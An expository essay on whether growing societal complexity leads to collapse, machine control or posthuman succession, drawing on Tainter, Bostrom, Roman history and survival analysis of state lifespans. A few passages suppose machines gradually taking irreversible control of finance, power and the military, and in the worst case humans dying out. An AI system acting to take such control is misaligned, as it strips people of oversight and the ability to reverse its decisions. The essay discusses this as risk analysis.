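# Technological complexity and the long-run future: collapse, machine control or posthuman succession

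## The question and its terms

Over the past ten thousand years human societies have tended to become more complex. They have more people, more specialised jobs and more kinds of technology, and they need more administration to coordinate them. Some researchers argue that this growth undermines itself, so that an advanced technological civilisation must eventually break down. Other writers expect the growth to continue until machines, or far more capable descendants of humans, take over. Collapse has mostly interested archaeologists and researchers who study accidents, while machine control and posthuman successors have mostly interested philosophers and futurists.

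A short exchange in April 2008 put these expectations side by side. In *Why the demise of civilisation may be inevitable* (2008), a New Scientist cover story, Debora MacKenzie reported on researchers who hold that a society becomes increasingly fragile past a certain level of complexity, until even a minor disturbance can bring it down. A blogger writing as Al Fin replied that most of the experts in the article did not really know what they were talking about and spoke in abstractions about problems that might never occur. But he conceded that a large war would soon knock out satellites, cables and financial networks, and that most cities hold only a few days' food. He proposed using fast-moving technology to make people more intelligent, so that they could foresee more contingencies and plan for them. Human-level AI might help, he thought, but people had to end up smarter than their machines,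 because trusting our fate to machines that nobody can understand would replace one vulnerability with a more dangerous one.

In *Civilization's Demise*, a post of 12 April 2008, Mike Treder quoted Al Fin at length and doubted him. Treder pictured a narrow ridge between collapse through overuse or misuse of technology and surrender to the machines, and he thought enhanced humans were unlikely to stay on it with their historic institutions intact. He thought it likelier that our civilisation will end, as every earlier one has, and that posthumans, perhaps human-machine hybrids, bio-engineered chimeras or virtual superintelligences, will build the next one on top of it. Otherwise, he suggested, civilisations may keep rising and dying, with none lasting long enough to escape the solar system. Treder barely explained how any of this would happen, but his list of outcomes is a good place to start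 if its terms are clearly defined.

### Definitions

A society's complexity is the number of different parts, roles and technologies in it, together with the organisation that connects them. Joseph Tainter, the archaeologist whose work most of this debate goes back to, similarly describes social complexity as differentiation in structure and behaviour, and/or the degree to which organisation constrains behaviour (Tainter 2006). MacKenzie illustrates it with the Sumerians. Rain was patchy, so they dug irrigation canals. The canals silted up, so they organised dredging crews. Bigger harvests fed a bigger population, which needed more canals, then a bureaucracy to maintain them, then taxes to pay the bureaucrats, then tax inspectors and a system of records. Each step solved a problem and added new kinds of jobs and rules.

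Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". A level is established if the society has held it, or been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes the Carolingian empire, which he regards as a failed attempt at empire building. A loss is rapid if it takes no more than a few decades. He calls slower or milder losses weakness and decline. After a collapse, the people who remain live in a society with fewer ranks and specialists, weaker central control, less trade, less monumental building and a smaller territory under one government.

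The Classic Maya are the standard but disputed example of collapse. Their age of divine kings ended between 900 and 1000 CE, and scholars still disagree about whether Maya society collapsed or only its rulers did. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo take this dispute as a sign that definitions like Tainter's measure the wrong thing. By that standard, the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse, and most people would celebrate it. They propose that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its population and the loss is hard to reverse. Whether the Maya collapsed would then depend on whether people died of hunger, disease and war or moved away in search of something better.

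Their objection is fair, and it is a reason not to treat "collapse" as a synonym for disaster. For a modern industrial society, though, the two definitions probably describe the same event. Tainter told MacKenzie that today's population depends on fossil fuels and industrial agriculture, and that without them the population decline would be "too gruesome to think about". His time limit is harder to defend. *How Civilizations Fall*, which presents a rival theory of collapse, points out that many of Tainter's own examples took centuries.

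Extinction is the death of all humans, whether or not anything succeeds them. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a pandemic that kills everyone it infects. It could kill 95 percent of humanity or more without causing extinction if some groups quarantined themselves in time. The species would die out only if the pandemic reached all of those groups.

Succession is the transfer of control over civilisation from humans to machines or posthumans. It could happen even if everyone stayed alive and well fed. In a slight extension of Al Fin's worry, people might let machines run the banks, the power grid and the army until the machines' decisions become too intricate for anyone to follow, and eventually nobody can reverse them.

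A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities, such as lifespan or intellect, far exceed the present human range. One example would be Bostrom's upload, a human mind copied into a computer by scanning the brain in fine detail and running a model of its network of neurons. It would not age, could keep backups of itself, and could multiply as fast as a computer can copy a large file.

Fragility is a system's tendency to fail badly under a shock beyond what it was designed to handle, and resilience is its ability to keep working through a shock or to recover from it. MacKenzie illustrated both with two plagues in a companion article, which Utah State University excerpted in *'Are We Doomed?' USU Researcher Explores Societal Collapse* (2008). The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population without causing European civilisation to collapse, but the Roman empire went into a downward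 spiral after a plague with a similar death rate struck around AD 170. Tainter argues that Rome had more parts that depended on one another, so the loss of peasants reduced tax revenue, which weakened the army, and the invaders it could no longer keep out did further damage to the farms. The comparison is weak evidence for the theory, because much besides complexity changed in the twelve centuries between the plagues, and the western empire outlived its plague by some three hundred years.

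A system can also be both steady and fragile. MacKenzie gives the example of forests, drawing on work by the ecologist Buzz Holling. As a forest matures, specialist species may replace generalists, and the forest becomes very steady under ordinary conditions, but an unusual drought or insect outbreak can then make it collapse. Resilience, by contrast, requires spare capacity for solving problems, as Tainter argues in *Complexity, problem-solving, sustainability and resilience* (2014), and a society already using all its capacity does not have this.

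According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Dr. Joseph A. Tainter on models of collapse resiliency and sustainability* (2003), Tainter finds three long-run outcomes in the historical record: collapse, resilience through simplification, and continued growth in complexity supported by rising energy supplies. Byzantium is his example of simplification. After the empire lost most of its territory to the Arabs, its cities mostly disappeared, literacy declined and a peasant militia replaced the professional army, but the state survived. Tainter told MacKenzie that he knew of no other civilisation that had declined without falling.

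### How the events combine

Collapse, extinction and succession are separate events, and any of them can happen without the other two. Every collapse in the archaeological record left survivors, and humans stayed in charge. A severe enough pandemic could kill everyone within months and leave no successor. Machines could take control of a society while its people survive and it keeps growing richer and more complex.

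These outcomes can also occur together, and then their order matters. Survivors of a collapse might dwindle over generations until none are left. Posthumans might build on the ruins of a civilisation that fell for unrelated reasons, which is roughly what Treder expects. Succession might also lead to collapse, because once people have forgotten how to run the systems that machines run for them, society fails if the machines do. In the worst sequence, machines take control, humans die out, and the machines' own civilisation then breaks down.

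Suppose that over some centuries everybody chooses to become posthuman and nobody is killed. Bostrom counts this as one of two ways for the human species to go extinct, the other being to die out without any meaningful continuation. That is reasonable biologically, since *Homo sapiens* would be gone. But it groups a population that has changed with one that has died, and most people would mainly want to know which of the two had happened. Under the narrower definition of extinction, the change would count only as succession.

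### Bostrom's four families

Bostrom groups humanity's possible long-run futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. They differ in the path that technological development takes.

In the extinction scenarios, human development ends. Bostrom expects the greatest risks to come from human activity, because humans have survived volcanoes and meteorites for tens of thousands of years but have no such record with engineered viruses. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who estimated a 30 percent chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries, and adds that such estimates may be too high, since scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

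A single collapse is not a separate family, because Bostrom treats it as a setback from which humanity could recover. Collapse shapes the long run only if it keeps happening, and he argues that even then the cycle would probably end eventually. He also observes that all historical collapses were local, and that other advanced societies could continue where the fallen one left off. This weakens the argument from precedent in both MacKenzie's article and Treder's post. Past cases show that individual states and empires break down, but they are much weaker evidence about a single connected global civilisation, which has no neighbours either to continue its work or to conquer it.

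A plateau is a future in which technology levels off permanently while life remains recognisably human. Bostrom considers the possible causes of a plateau and thinks one is unlikely. Physical law does not seem to forbid a posthuman condition. Difficulty would only delay it, as long as the work can be divided into steps that people can manage one at a time. A decision to stop would have to be worldwide and permanent, and the mind control or surveillance needed to enforce it might change human life beyond recognition. He allows that a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance could maintain a plateau for a long time.

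The cause closest to Tainter's argument is a limit on social organisation, where societies might become too complex to advance any further. Bostrom replies that such a limit would have to produce stagnation instead of collapse, and that it is unclear whether posthuman technology needs a more complex society than the present one. He gives no evidence for this doubt, but it matters to the argument. If every new technology brings more specialists and more supervision, Tainter's argument about complexity also applies to the development of posthuman technology.

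For the posthumanity family Bostrom gives a list of criteria. A posthuman condition has at least one of these features:

- a population above one trillion persons;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations;
- almost total control, for most people most of the time, over what their senses take in;
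- human psychological suffering that has become rare;
- any other change of comparable size or depth.

He admits that the thresholds are vague and arbitrary. They also describe a state of the world rather than a kind of being, so a trillion people with ordinary bodies and minds would meet the first criterion. A posthuman condition therefore need not involve succession.

Treder's outcomes fit into this scheme unevenly.

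| Outcome in Treder's post | Events involved | Place among Bostrom's families |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse through overuse or misuse of technology | Collapse, or extinction if nobody survives | Extinction if nobody survives; otherwise none until the aftermath is known |
| Surrender to machines | Succession, with or without extinction | Posthumanity under the last criterion, plateau if the machines freeze development, extinction if they kill everyone |
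| Posthumans build a new civilisation on the old | Collapse or gradual replacement, with succession | Posthumanity |
| Endless rise and fall | Repeated collapse | Recurrent collapse |
| Enhanced humans keep the existing order | None, if enhancement stays modest | Plateau, or posthumanity if enhancement goes far enough |

Treder's fear of surrender to machines fits Bostrom's categories worst, because Bostrom sorts futures by level of development, not by who is in charge. Treder has no category for a plateau without enhancement, in which people much like us live with somewhat more advanced technology.

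### Three claims in one slogan

"Complexity leads to collapse" can refer to three different claims, all of which appear in MacKenzie's article. She writes that Yaneer Bar-Yam, head of the New England Complex Systems Institute, reached the same conclusion by studying complex systems that Tainter had reached by studying history. Their reasons differ, even if their conclusion may be the same.

Tainter argues that each added layer of organisation takes energy to maintain and returns less than the layer before. Eventually upkeep uses everything the society has, leaving no reserves for a bad harvest or an invasion.

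The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and the sociologist Charles Perrow argue that failures spread more easily as connections tighten. In Homer-Dixon's example, a connection between two villages helps at first, because a village whose crop fails can get food from the other. As they come to depend on each other more closely, trouble in either hurts both. MacKenzie's modern examples are products that only one factory in the world makes and the blackouts of 2003, when apparently insignificant nodes failed and large areas of North America and Europe lost power. The futurologist Ray Hammond told her that he foresaw no such collapse, because distributed decision-making makes modern western societies more resilient than the Soviet Union was. He and Homer-Dixon could both be right, at different densities of connection, but nobody in the article offered a way to measure where connection stops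 helping and starts to hurt.

Bar-Yam adds that a complex society eventually exceeds what any person at the top of a hierarchy can understand. Decisions then pass to networks, and nobody can be sure which parts of the network are critical. He compares random damage to a networked society with cutting a chunk off a sheep, which may or may not survive, depending on the chunk. We know which parts of a sheep are vital, but we may not learn which parts of a civilisation are vital until after the damage is done.

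A society can have any one of these problems without the others. A country with abundant cheap energy can still lose power when one node fails, and a loosely connected empire can still ruin itself paying officials and soldiers. The remedies also differ and sometimes conflict. Homer-Dixon recommends larger inventories and spare capacity in the power grid. These would stop failures from spreading, but they cost money and so would make Tainter's problem slightly worse. He warns that competing firms will not pay for them unless governments subsidise some inefficiency.

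The distinction also shows that the two sides in 2008 were partly addressing different problems. Tainter doubts that technology can save civilisation because of costs. He argues that even a society with cheap new energy will meet diminishing returns again, and that innovation may be subject to them too. Al Fin's smarter humans address the problem of understanding. They would answer Tainter's objection only if they also made innovation cheaper, and Al Fin gave no argument that they would.

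## Diminishing returns on complexity

Tainter developed the argument about upkeep in his 1988 book, which treats societies as organisations for solving problems. They usually solve a problem by adding something that takes energy to maintain, as the Sumerians did with their canals. Before fossil fuels, that energy was mostly human labour and the food to support it, so each new clerk or soldier meant that farming families gave up a little more grain.

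People tend to try the cheapest solutions first. They farm in ways that need little labour before ways that need a lot, and they mine the shallow seams before the deep ones. A part-time leader comes before a full-time one, and a general administrator before a staff of specialists. Later problems therefore get more expensive solutions. Tainter describes the result as a declining marginal return, where the marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of investment. (The average return is the total benefit divided by the total investment. The difference matters later.)

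Suppose a farming population produces about 2,000 calories per person per day without any officials. The soil deteriorates and output drops, so an administration forms to organise irrigation. Output returns to 2,000 calories, but people now also have to feed the administrators. Tainter thinks a great deal of complexity takes more resources in this way but only restores the earlier position. It also tends to accumulate, because taxes, armies and numbers of specialists rarely shrink once a problem has passed.

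He argues that a society can't stop at the best level of complexity because new problems keep arising. Foragers can scatter when food runs short, but a dense farming population usually has nowhere to go and has to respond by organising.

Falling returns then weaken a society in two ways. First, it loses its reserves. A state can plan for local crop failures and border raids, which happen all the time, but without stored grain or spare farmland, a rare large shock can break it. Second, it loses support as people get less and less for their taxes. Some decide they would do better alone and rebel, leave, or stop caring whether the state survives.

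### The curve in numbers

Tainter draws the process as a hump-shaped curve, with the level of complexity along the bottom and its benefits up the side. The slope is the marginal return. In the invented example below, each layer of organisation uses 10 units of grain a year.

| Layers | Total cost | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last layer | Left over as reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
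| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | 35 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 95 | 20 | 55 |
| 5 | 50 | 105 | 10 | 55 |
| 6 | 60 | 105 | 0 | 45 |
| 7 | 70 | 75 | −30 | 5 |

The seventh layer does harm because the taxes that pay for it ruin some of the farms. The society gets a total benefit of 75 with either three layers or seven, but a drought that destroys 30 units would ruin it only if it had seven.

The example also shows a gap in the argument. Tainter thinks a society starts to become vulnerable when the marginal return starts to fall, which here happens after the third layer. But the fourth layer still adds to the reserve. Reserves shrink only when a new layer returns less than it uses, which here happens from the sixth layer on. A society that knew these figures would stop at four or five layers.

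He would answer that the society can't simply stay as it is. If the sixth layer is an army that prevents an invasion from destroying 40 units, it is worth 40 units, even though the benefit column stays at 105. I think this is fair, but it makes the theory much harder to check, because the benefit of a layer is then often a loss that never happened.

### Rome

Under the Roman Republic, conquest paid for itself. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. When they annexed the kingdom of Pergamon in 130 BC, the state budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces, and Pompey's conquest of Syria in 63 BC brought it to 340 million. Tainter calls this kind of gain an energy subsidy, meaning a new source of energy that supports further complexity. Rome gained this energy by taking the harvests, labour and savings of other peoples.

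Rome plundered each province once but had to pay for its governors and garrisons for centuries. Of the remaining targets, Parthia, the empire to the east, was too strong and too far away, and the peoples on the German frontier were not worth the cost of conquering. Distance made everything more expensive, and a wagonload of wheat doubled in price over 480 kilometres of road. Augustus, the first emperor, largely ended the expansion, and from then on the state had to fund itself from each year's harvest.

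That was enough for ordinary years. In emergencies, emperors sold imperial treasures or put less silver in the coins, which Nero began doing in AD 64. The denarius, the silver coin that paid the troops, averaged about 92 percent silver under Nero and 58 percent under Septimius Severus (193–211). By the 260s, a newer coin with a face value of two denarii contained less than 5 percent. Soldiers' pay rose from 225 denarii a year under Augustus to 750 by 235. Debasement let the government put off the cost of a crisis until prices rose, when others would have to bear it.

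Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire nearly broke up in civil wars and invasions. Diocletian and Constantine rescued it by making the state much bigger. The army grew from about 300,000 men to at least 500,000, and the civil service perhaps doubled. Small landowners owed about a third of their crops in tax, and the government demanded the land tax even on land nobody was farming. In some provinces farmers had abandoned between a third and a half of the arable land by the reign of Valens (364–378). Constantine's government tied tenants to the estates they worked. By the fifth century some of the population welcomed the invaders, and many more did nothing to stop them. The last western emperor fell in 476.

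Tainter compares Roman defeats in two periods to show that Rome had lost its reserves. Rome survived military disasters against Hannibal in the late third century BC, but losses that were smaller relative to its size and wealth gravely weakened it at the battle of Hadrianople in AD 378. He also points out that North Africa became more prosperous under the Vandals, then less prosperous when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

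The Roman case is good evidence that costs rose, but weaker evidence about benefits. The enlarged state of the fourth century helped keep the western empire going for almost two more centuries. Tainter writes that it brought no increase in benefits, but protection from invasion is a benefit to taxpayers. Bad luck also contributed to the rise in costs. The plague that broke out in 165 or 166, which MacKenzie compared with the Black Death, would have raised the cost per taxpayer of any government, however simple.

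The eastern half of the empire had the same institutions but outlived the western half by centuries. Tainter attributes this to the east being richer and easier to defend. The western budget was only about a third of the eastern one, and the west had more than twice as much northern frontier to guard. He is probably right, but since the two halves were about equally complex, this means that wealth and geography decided which one fell.

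### Modern evidence

Tainter collected modern figures on farming, energy, research, education, government and medicine. An inflation-adjusted dollar invested in energy production yielded about 2.25 million British thermal units in 1960 and 1.85 million in 1976. The number of industrial researchers in the United States, excluding those on government projects, grew 5.6 times between 1930 and 1954, but companies took out only 23 percent more patents in the late 1950s than in the late 1930s. Economists have since studied research productivity with better data. Britain's navy shrank from 542 capital ships in 1914 to 114 in 1967, while the number of Admiralty officials and clerks grew from 4,366 to 33,574.

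These figures vary a lot in quality. Ships per clerk is a poor measure of what a navy achieves, because a 1967 ship could do things that no 1914 ship could. A 1924 Soviet study by S. G. Strumilin has the right form, because it gives the benefit of each successive step. Strumilin reported that each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5 percent, the third year by 8 percent, and the fourth to sixth years by 4 or 5 percent each.

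The health figures are the most striking, and they don't have this form. In 1930 the United States spent 3.3 percent of its gross national product (GNP) on health, and life expectancy was 59.7 years. In 1982 it spent 10.5 percent, and life expectancy was 74.5 years. Tainter divides the years by the percentage:

- 1930: 59.7 / 3.3 = 18.1 years per percentage point
- 1982: 74.5 / 10.5 = 7.1 years per percentage point

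He concludes that the productivity of the health system fell by over 57 percent. (His endpoints actually give about 61 percent.) But this is an average return, and it credits health spending with every year that anybody lives, including all the years they would have lived without a doctor. The marginal return is the number of extra years divided by the number of extra percentage points:

(74.5 − 59.7) / (10.5 − 3.3) = 14.8 / 7.2 ≈ 2.1 years per extra point

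A single marginal figure can't show a decline, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. The average would have fallen just as far if the marginal return had stayed constant. If each extra point had always added 2.1 years, life expectancy would be about 52.9 + 2.1*s*, where *s* is the percentage of GNP spent on health, and the index would be 52.9/*s* + 2.1. The first term shrinks as spending rises, so the index would drop from 18.1 to 7.1 without diminishing returns.

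Human lifespan also has a ceiling. To keep the index at 18.1 while spending 10.5 percent of GNP on health, Americans would have needed to live 190 years on average. Lifespans can't triple the way health spending's share of income can, so the index must fall in any country that keeps raising that share, whether its institutions are thriving or decaying.

The claim behind the index may still be true. The American economy grew so much over those fifty years that each percentage point in 1982 represented far more money, so 2.1 years per point overstates how productive the spending was. Better food and sanitation also account for some of the gain, as Tainter notes. His explanation is sensible. Doctors dealt first with the diseases that were cheap to cure, and the basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000. But a rich country that pays a lot for a few more years of life may just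 be buying what it wants rather than running out of reserves.

### Why a modern collapse would be global

Tainter does not think falling returns always lead to collapse, because a state can collapse only in a power vacuum. Otherwise, a strong neighbour takes over its territory and goes on governing it. The Ottoman empire, for example, gradually lost land to its rivals without a sudden loss of complexity.

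Competition also stops states from cutting their costs. A state that reduces its army or administration while its rivals keep theirs risks being conquered, so they all keep spending even when it makes nobody safer. Eventually they may exhaust themselves together. Tainter explains the fall of the Maya cities this way, and that of the Mycenaean kingdoms of Bronze Age Greece. In each case, neighbouring states collapsed at roughly the same time.

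Complex states now occupy nearly all of the habitable world, so he sees three possibilities for a failing state. A neighbour can absorb it, a stronger power or an international lender can support it, or its own people can go on sustaining it, however little they get in return. On this view no modern nation can collapse alone, and any future collapse will be global. He adds that it would be as foolhardy for one country to shrink its economy voluntarily as to disarm on its own.

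Somalia is a problem for this argument. Its central government fell in 1991, no neighbour absorbed the country, and foreign aid and troops failed for many years to restore a national government. A state can apparently still collapse alone if nobody wants to pay to govern it. The argument is more convincing for major powers, whose territory and resources their rivals would want. Even major powers may collapse "together" only in a loose sense, since the southern Maya cities took about a century to fall.

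If a country can neither conquer new land nor safely simplify, the remaining option is a new source of energy. Tainter wanted every industrialised country to make the search for one a top priority, even if living standards had to fall to pay for the research. He thought there was time, because the major powers could finance complexity well into the future despite falling returns, and he wasn't sure that industrial society as a whole had reached the turning point. He thought new energy might not raise the return on complexity, but would make complexity easier to sustain.

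As the English cut down their forests, they turned reluctantly to coal, which was dirtier than wood and cost more to dig and transport. The mines got deeper and flooded, and engineers developed the steam engine to pump them out. Tainter rightly uses this story as an example of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns on one fuel also helped to start the Industrial Revolution, so a falling return on one resource is a poor guide to what happens to a whole society.

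### Can the theory be tested?

Tainter says he chose his modern examples "eclectically", and he allows that there may be exceptions, such as microprocessors. He argues that returns should fall because people use up the easiest solutions first, which is a good reason to expect falling returns within one technology or branch of science. However, a new technology can start a new curve of returns, and we can't tell how often that happens from a list of cases where returns declined.

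His historical evidence has a similar weakness. The three societies he studies in detail all collapsed: western Rome, the lowland Maya, and Chaco, a network of communities in the American Southwest. Without a sample that includes societies that didn't collapse, we can't know how many survived long periods of falling returns.

The benefits of complexity are also hard to measure. Food, safety and political loyalty have no common unit, and Tainter concedes that ancient societies can't be tested quantitatively because none of those that collapsed kept detailed enough records. Chaco probably comes closest to having a measurable benefit. Its communities shared resources across a region, which helps when places have good and bad years at different times. As more communities joined, the network became less diverse and less effective. It took on a major building programme at the same time, and people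 left when a long drought came.

Another worry is that the theory is too broad. Tainter considers it a strength that his theory can absorb rival explanations of collapse. If a drought or an invasion destroyed a state, falling returns explain why it had no reserves. If its rulers seem incompetent, he replies that almost any ruler looks good while returns are rising and bad while they are falling. But an invasion also makes defence more expensive, which lowers returns, so the same event can count as both the shock and the evidence of earlier weakness. And if returns fall without a collapse, he can say that collapse requires a power vacuum and there was none.

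Still, the theory makes testable predictions. A society with rising returns and growing reserves should not fall to a moderate shock, and a society that does fall to one should show signs of weakness beforehand. Rome fits the second prediction at least partly, because Nero started debasing the coinage a century before the plague and the German wars of the 160s. Tainter also accepts that a nuclear war could cause a collapse for reasons unrelated to marginal returns.

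### A model of the curve

In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2019) tried to derive Tainter's curve from physical assumptions. They model a society as a chain of energy stocks, similar to a food chain, that dissipates the energy of the available resources. One stock is a non-renewable resource that the society exploits. Another, which they call the Economy, stands for capital, and they assume complexity is proportional to its size. When they plot production from the resource against the size of the economy, they get a curve similar to Tainter's. The economy eventually declines, in some cases fast enough for them to call it a collapse.

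Two stocks are enough to show how such a curve can arise. As a simplified illustration, let *R* be the remaining resource and *C* the capital that extracts it, and let production be *P* = *kRC*, where *k* is a constant. Production depletes the resource. Capital grows in proportion to production, by a factor *a*, and wears out at a rate *d*:

- change in *R* per year = −*kRC*
- change in *C* per year = *akRC* − *dC*

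While the resource is plentiful, more capital means more production. Production peaks when the resource *R* is shrinking as fast, in percentage terms, as capital *C* is growing, both at the rate *kC*. After that, the resource shrinks faster than capital grows, so for a while the economy gets larger but produces less. Then production becomes too low to replace the capital that wears out, and the economy shrinks too.

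Bardi and colleagues show that Tainter's idea is coherent, since a society that lives on a finite resource can follow a path like the one he drew and can fall quickly at the end. But they assume that complexity rises and falls with capital, so they do not test his explanation that extra officials or rules bring smaller benefits. In the two-stock version, depletion alone produces the hump, and a society with no bureaucracy would follow the same path.

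The model's fit with Rome is also doubtful, because it assumes a non-renewable resource. Farming provided perhaps 90 percent of the later empire's revenue, and harvests are renewable, although soils and silver mines can run out. The model seems better suited to an economy that runs on coal and oil. Even there, it could test Tainter's theory only if researchers measured complexity separately from the size of the economy.

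### Is "collapse" the right word?

More basically, many historians doubt whether the events Tainter wants to explain were collapses at all. Haldon, Chase and colleagues, in *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), call for much more careful use of the word, as did earlier critics such as McAnany and Yoffee in *Questioning Collapse* (2009). They argue that distance in time misleads us. The Ottoman and Spanish empires lost their power over two or three centuries, and historians who have detailed records of this do not usually call it collapse. When the records are poor, it is easy to compress many lifetimes into a few dramatic sentences.

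They make the same point about western Rome. Invaders sacked cities and ravaged the countryside, but at any one time this affected only a few places, and most people carried on much as before. The surviving laments come from a small elite. By the later fifth century most people in the west had never known the empire at full strength, and they tended to see their world as the old one under new rulers.

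Haldon and colleagues would reserve the word "collapse" for cases that meet four conditions. The system must lose its identity, meaning that its main institutions and relationships disappear, and this must happen within years or decades. The consequences must be lasting and irreversible, and there must be a substantial loss of assets such as population, trade, knowledge and government. They suggest calling slower and more uneven change a "transformation".

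Whether the fall of western Rome counts as a collapse depends largely on when we say it began. The government lost most of its provinces within a few decades in the fifth century, but Tainter's explanation begins with Augustus, more than four centuries earlier. His theory could still hold if we called the fall a slow transformation, since falling returns can cause that too. He would also agree that life went on for most farmers. He regards collapse as a way of economising that may leave much of the population better off, and he criticises scholars who treat it as a catastrophe because the palaces and the literature disappear.

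Tainter thinks many people withdrew their support from the Roman Empire because it no longer gave them enough in return. But if most people barely noticed that the empire had gone, it is hard to believe they had deliberately chosen to stop supporting it. Heavy taxes could still have made them indifferent to its fate, and that may be enough for his argument.

Haldon and colleagues also stress that people respond to the problems they perceive, in ways that make sense to them. In medieval Gaelic Ireland, farmers repeatedly lost large numbers of cattle in severe weather. They almost certainly knew that their neighbours in Britain stored winter fodder, but they made little effort to do so themselves, and their leaders organised mass gatherings to pray for better weather. Irish winters were usually mild, and cattle raiding made it useful to keep the herds moving, so going without fodder may have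 taken fewer resources in most years. The example may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that societies meet each problem with the practical solution that takes the fewest resources.

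## What the record of past states shows

Tainter's three main cases all collapsed, so they can't show how often complex societies fail. Other researchers have collected the start and end dates of dozens or hundreds of states, including some that lasted a thousand years or more. If states keep adding complexity and complexity weakens them, old states should be more likely to end than young ones.

### Lifespans and risk

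Researchers test this with survival analysis, which doctors and engineers use to study deaths and breakdowns. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that something that still exists will end within the next year. In humans, the hazard doubles about every six or seven years of age, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

If the hazard stays constant, age makes no difference. With a constant hazard *h*, the share of states that last at least *t* years is

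*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)

and the average lifespan is 1/*h*. Statisticians call this exponential distribution memoryless, because a state that has lasted 300 years is exactly as likely to get through the next year as a new one. The reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE fit this pattern, as Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow*, found. Half of all reigns ended within about ten years, and half of the remainder within another ten. An emperor who had ruled for thirty years was no likelier to lose the throne in the following year than one who had just taken it, although he was a much older man.

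The hazard could also fall with age, so that the longer a state had lasted, the longer it would be expected to continue. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, traces this idea, Lindy's law, to comedians in a New York delicatessen who tried to predict how long each other's shows would run.

A rising hazard can be hard to detect. In the invented example below, one group of states has a constant hazard of 0.45 percent a year. In the other group, the hazard rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 percent over two centuries and then stays there. The average lifespan is close to 220 years in both groups.

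| Years since founding | Still standing, constant hazard | Still standing, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 92% |
| 100 | 64% | 78% |
| 200 | 41% | 45% |
| 300 | 26% | 22% |
| 400 | 17% | 11% |

The gap peaks at 14 percentage points after about a century, a difference of only six states in a sample of 41.

### Do states age?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, used dates that Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans followed an exponential distribution with an average of about 220 years, so an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, objects that the sample omits every empire after 600 CE and some before it.

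The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, including Kemp, got a different answer from a larger sample. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) found that the hazard rose over roughly the first 200 years of a state's existence and then levelled off. The pattern appeared both in 324 states from Kemp's MOROS database, covering 2000 BC to AD 1800, and in 291 from Seshat, a large databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. It also remained when the team left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes, according to the team's account in Bangladesh Post, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). Because historians dispute many dates, the team tried both early and late estimates.

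The risk stops rising once a state is 200 years old. States last 326 years on average, according to Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), but some coverage, such as Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), misreported 200 years as the typical lifespan.

"Ageing" is also a loose description of this result. A 90-year-old is in far more danger than a 60-year-old, but a state of 400 years was in about as much danger as one of 200. It may be more accurate to say that new states had some protection and then lost it. But the levelling-off doesn't prove that old states had stopped weakening. If fragile states fall early, the ones left are sturdier, and the hazard for the whole group can level off even while each surviving state weakens.

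Sample size explains only part of the disagreement with Arbesman. A sample of 41 would usually miss a rise like the one in the table, while a sample of 168 should usually reveal it. But Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires and again found that an exponential distribution fit the data, this time with an average of 298 years. His test was lenient because he estimated the average from the same data he was testing, and he points out that a good fit does not prove the distribution is exponential.

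Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each database counts as a state. Ciliberti's list includes short-lived states such as Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom and the Third Reich. Kemp required institutions that could work without relying on a ruler's personal charisma, which may have excluded some states that died with their founders. He did keep some very brief ones, such as China's Later Han dynasty, which lasted four years. Still, any database of ancient history will tend to miss states that fell before they left many records, which makes young states look safer than they were. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African politics, gives some reason to suspect this, because in some of the countries it covers, the hazard of regime change was high at first, then level, then rising again. Most regime changes leave the state in place, though, so this evidence is only indirect.

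The databases also differ on which states lasted longest. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires include Elam, in ancient Iran, and Venice, but Kemp excluded both because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. He excluded the Maya for the same reasons, so the largest study of how states end omits the standard example of collapse.

Many of the recorded ends of states were not collapses by Tainter's definition. Kemp's list includes Rome's change from republic to empire and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kemp compiled MOROS partly from Seshat.

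### Age, size and complexity

Even if states do age, complexity might not be the reason. In a Bangladesh Post article, the team suggests other causes, including growing inequality, conflict within the elite, environmental damage and disease in crowded cities. Scheffer told Resource that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. A direct test would score each state's complexity and compare the hazards of simple and complex states of the same age. Seshat could support such a test because it records government and technology as well as dates, but the lifespans that Scheffer and colleagues took from it can't show by themselves whether complexity is the reason.

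Size is the closest substitute for complexity in these studies. Kemp reports that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, less than half the figure for states in general. A conqueror can take that much land before building much of an administration, so although the shorter average seems to favour the view that complexity is dangerous, some of the largest empires may have fallen because they were too simple for their size.

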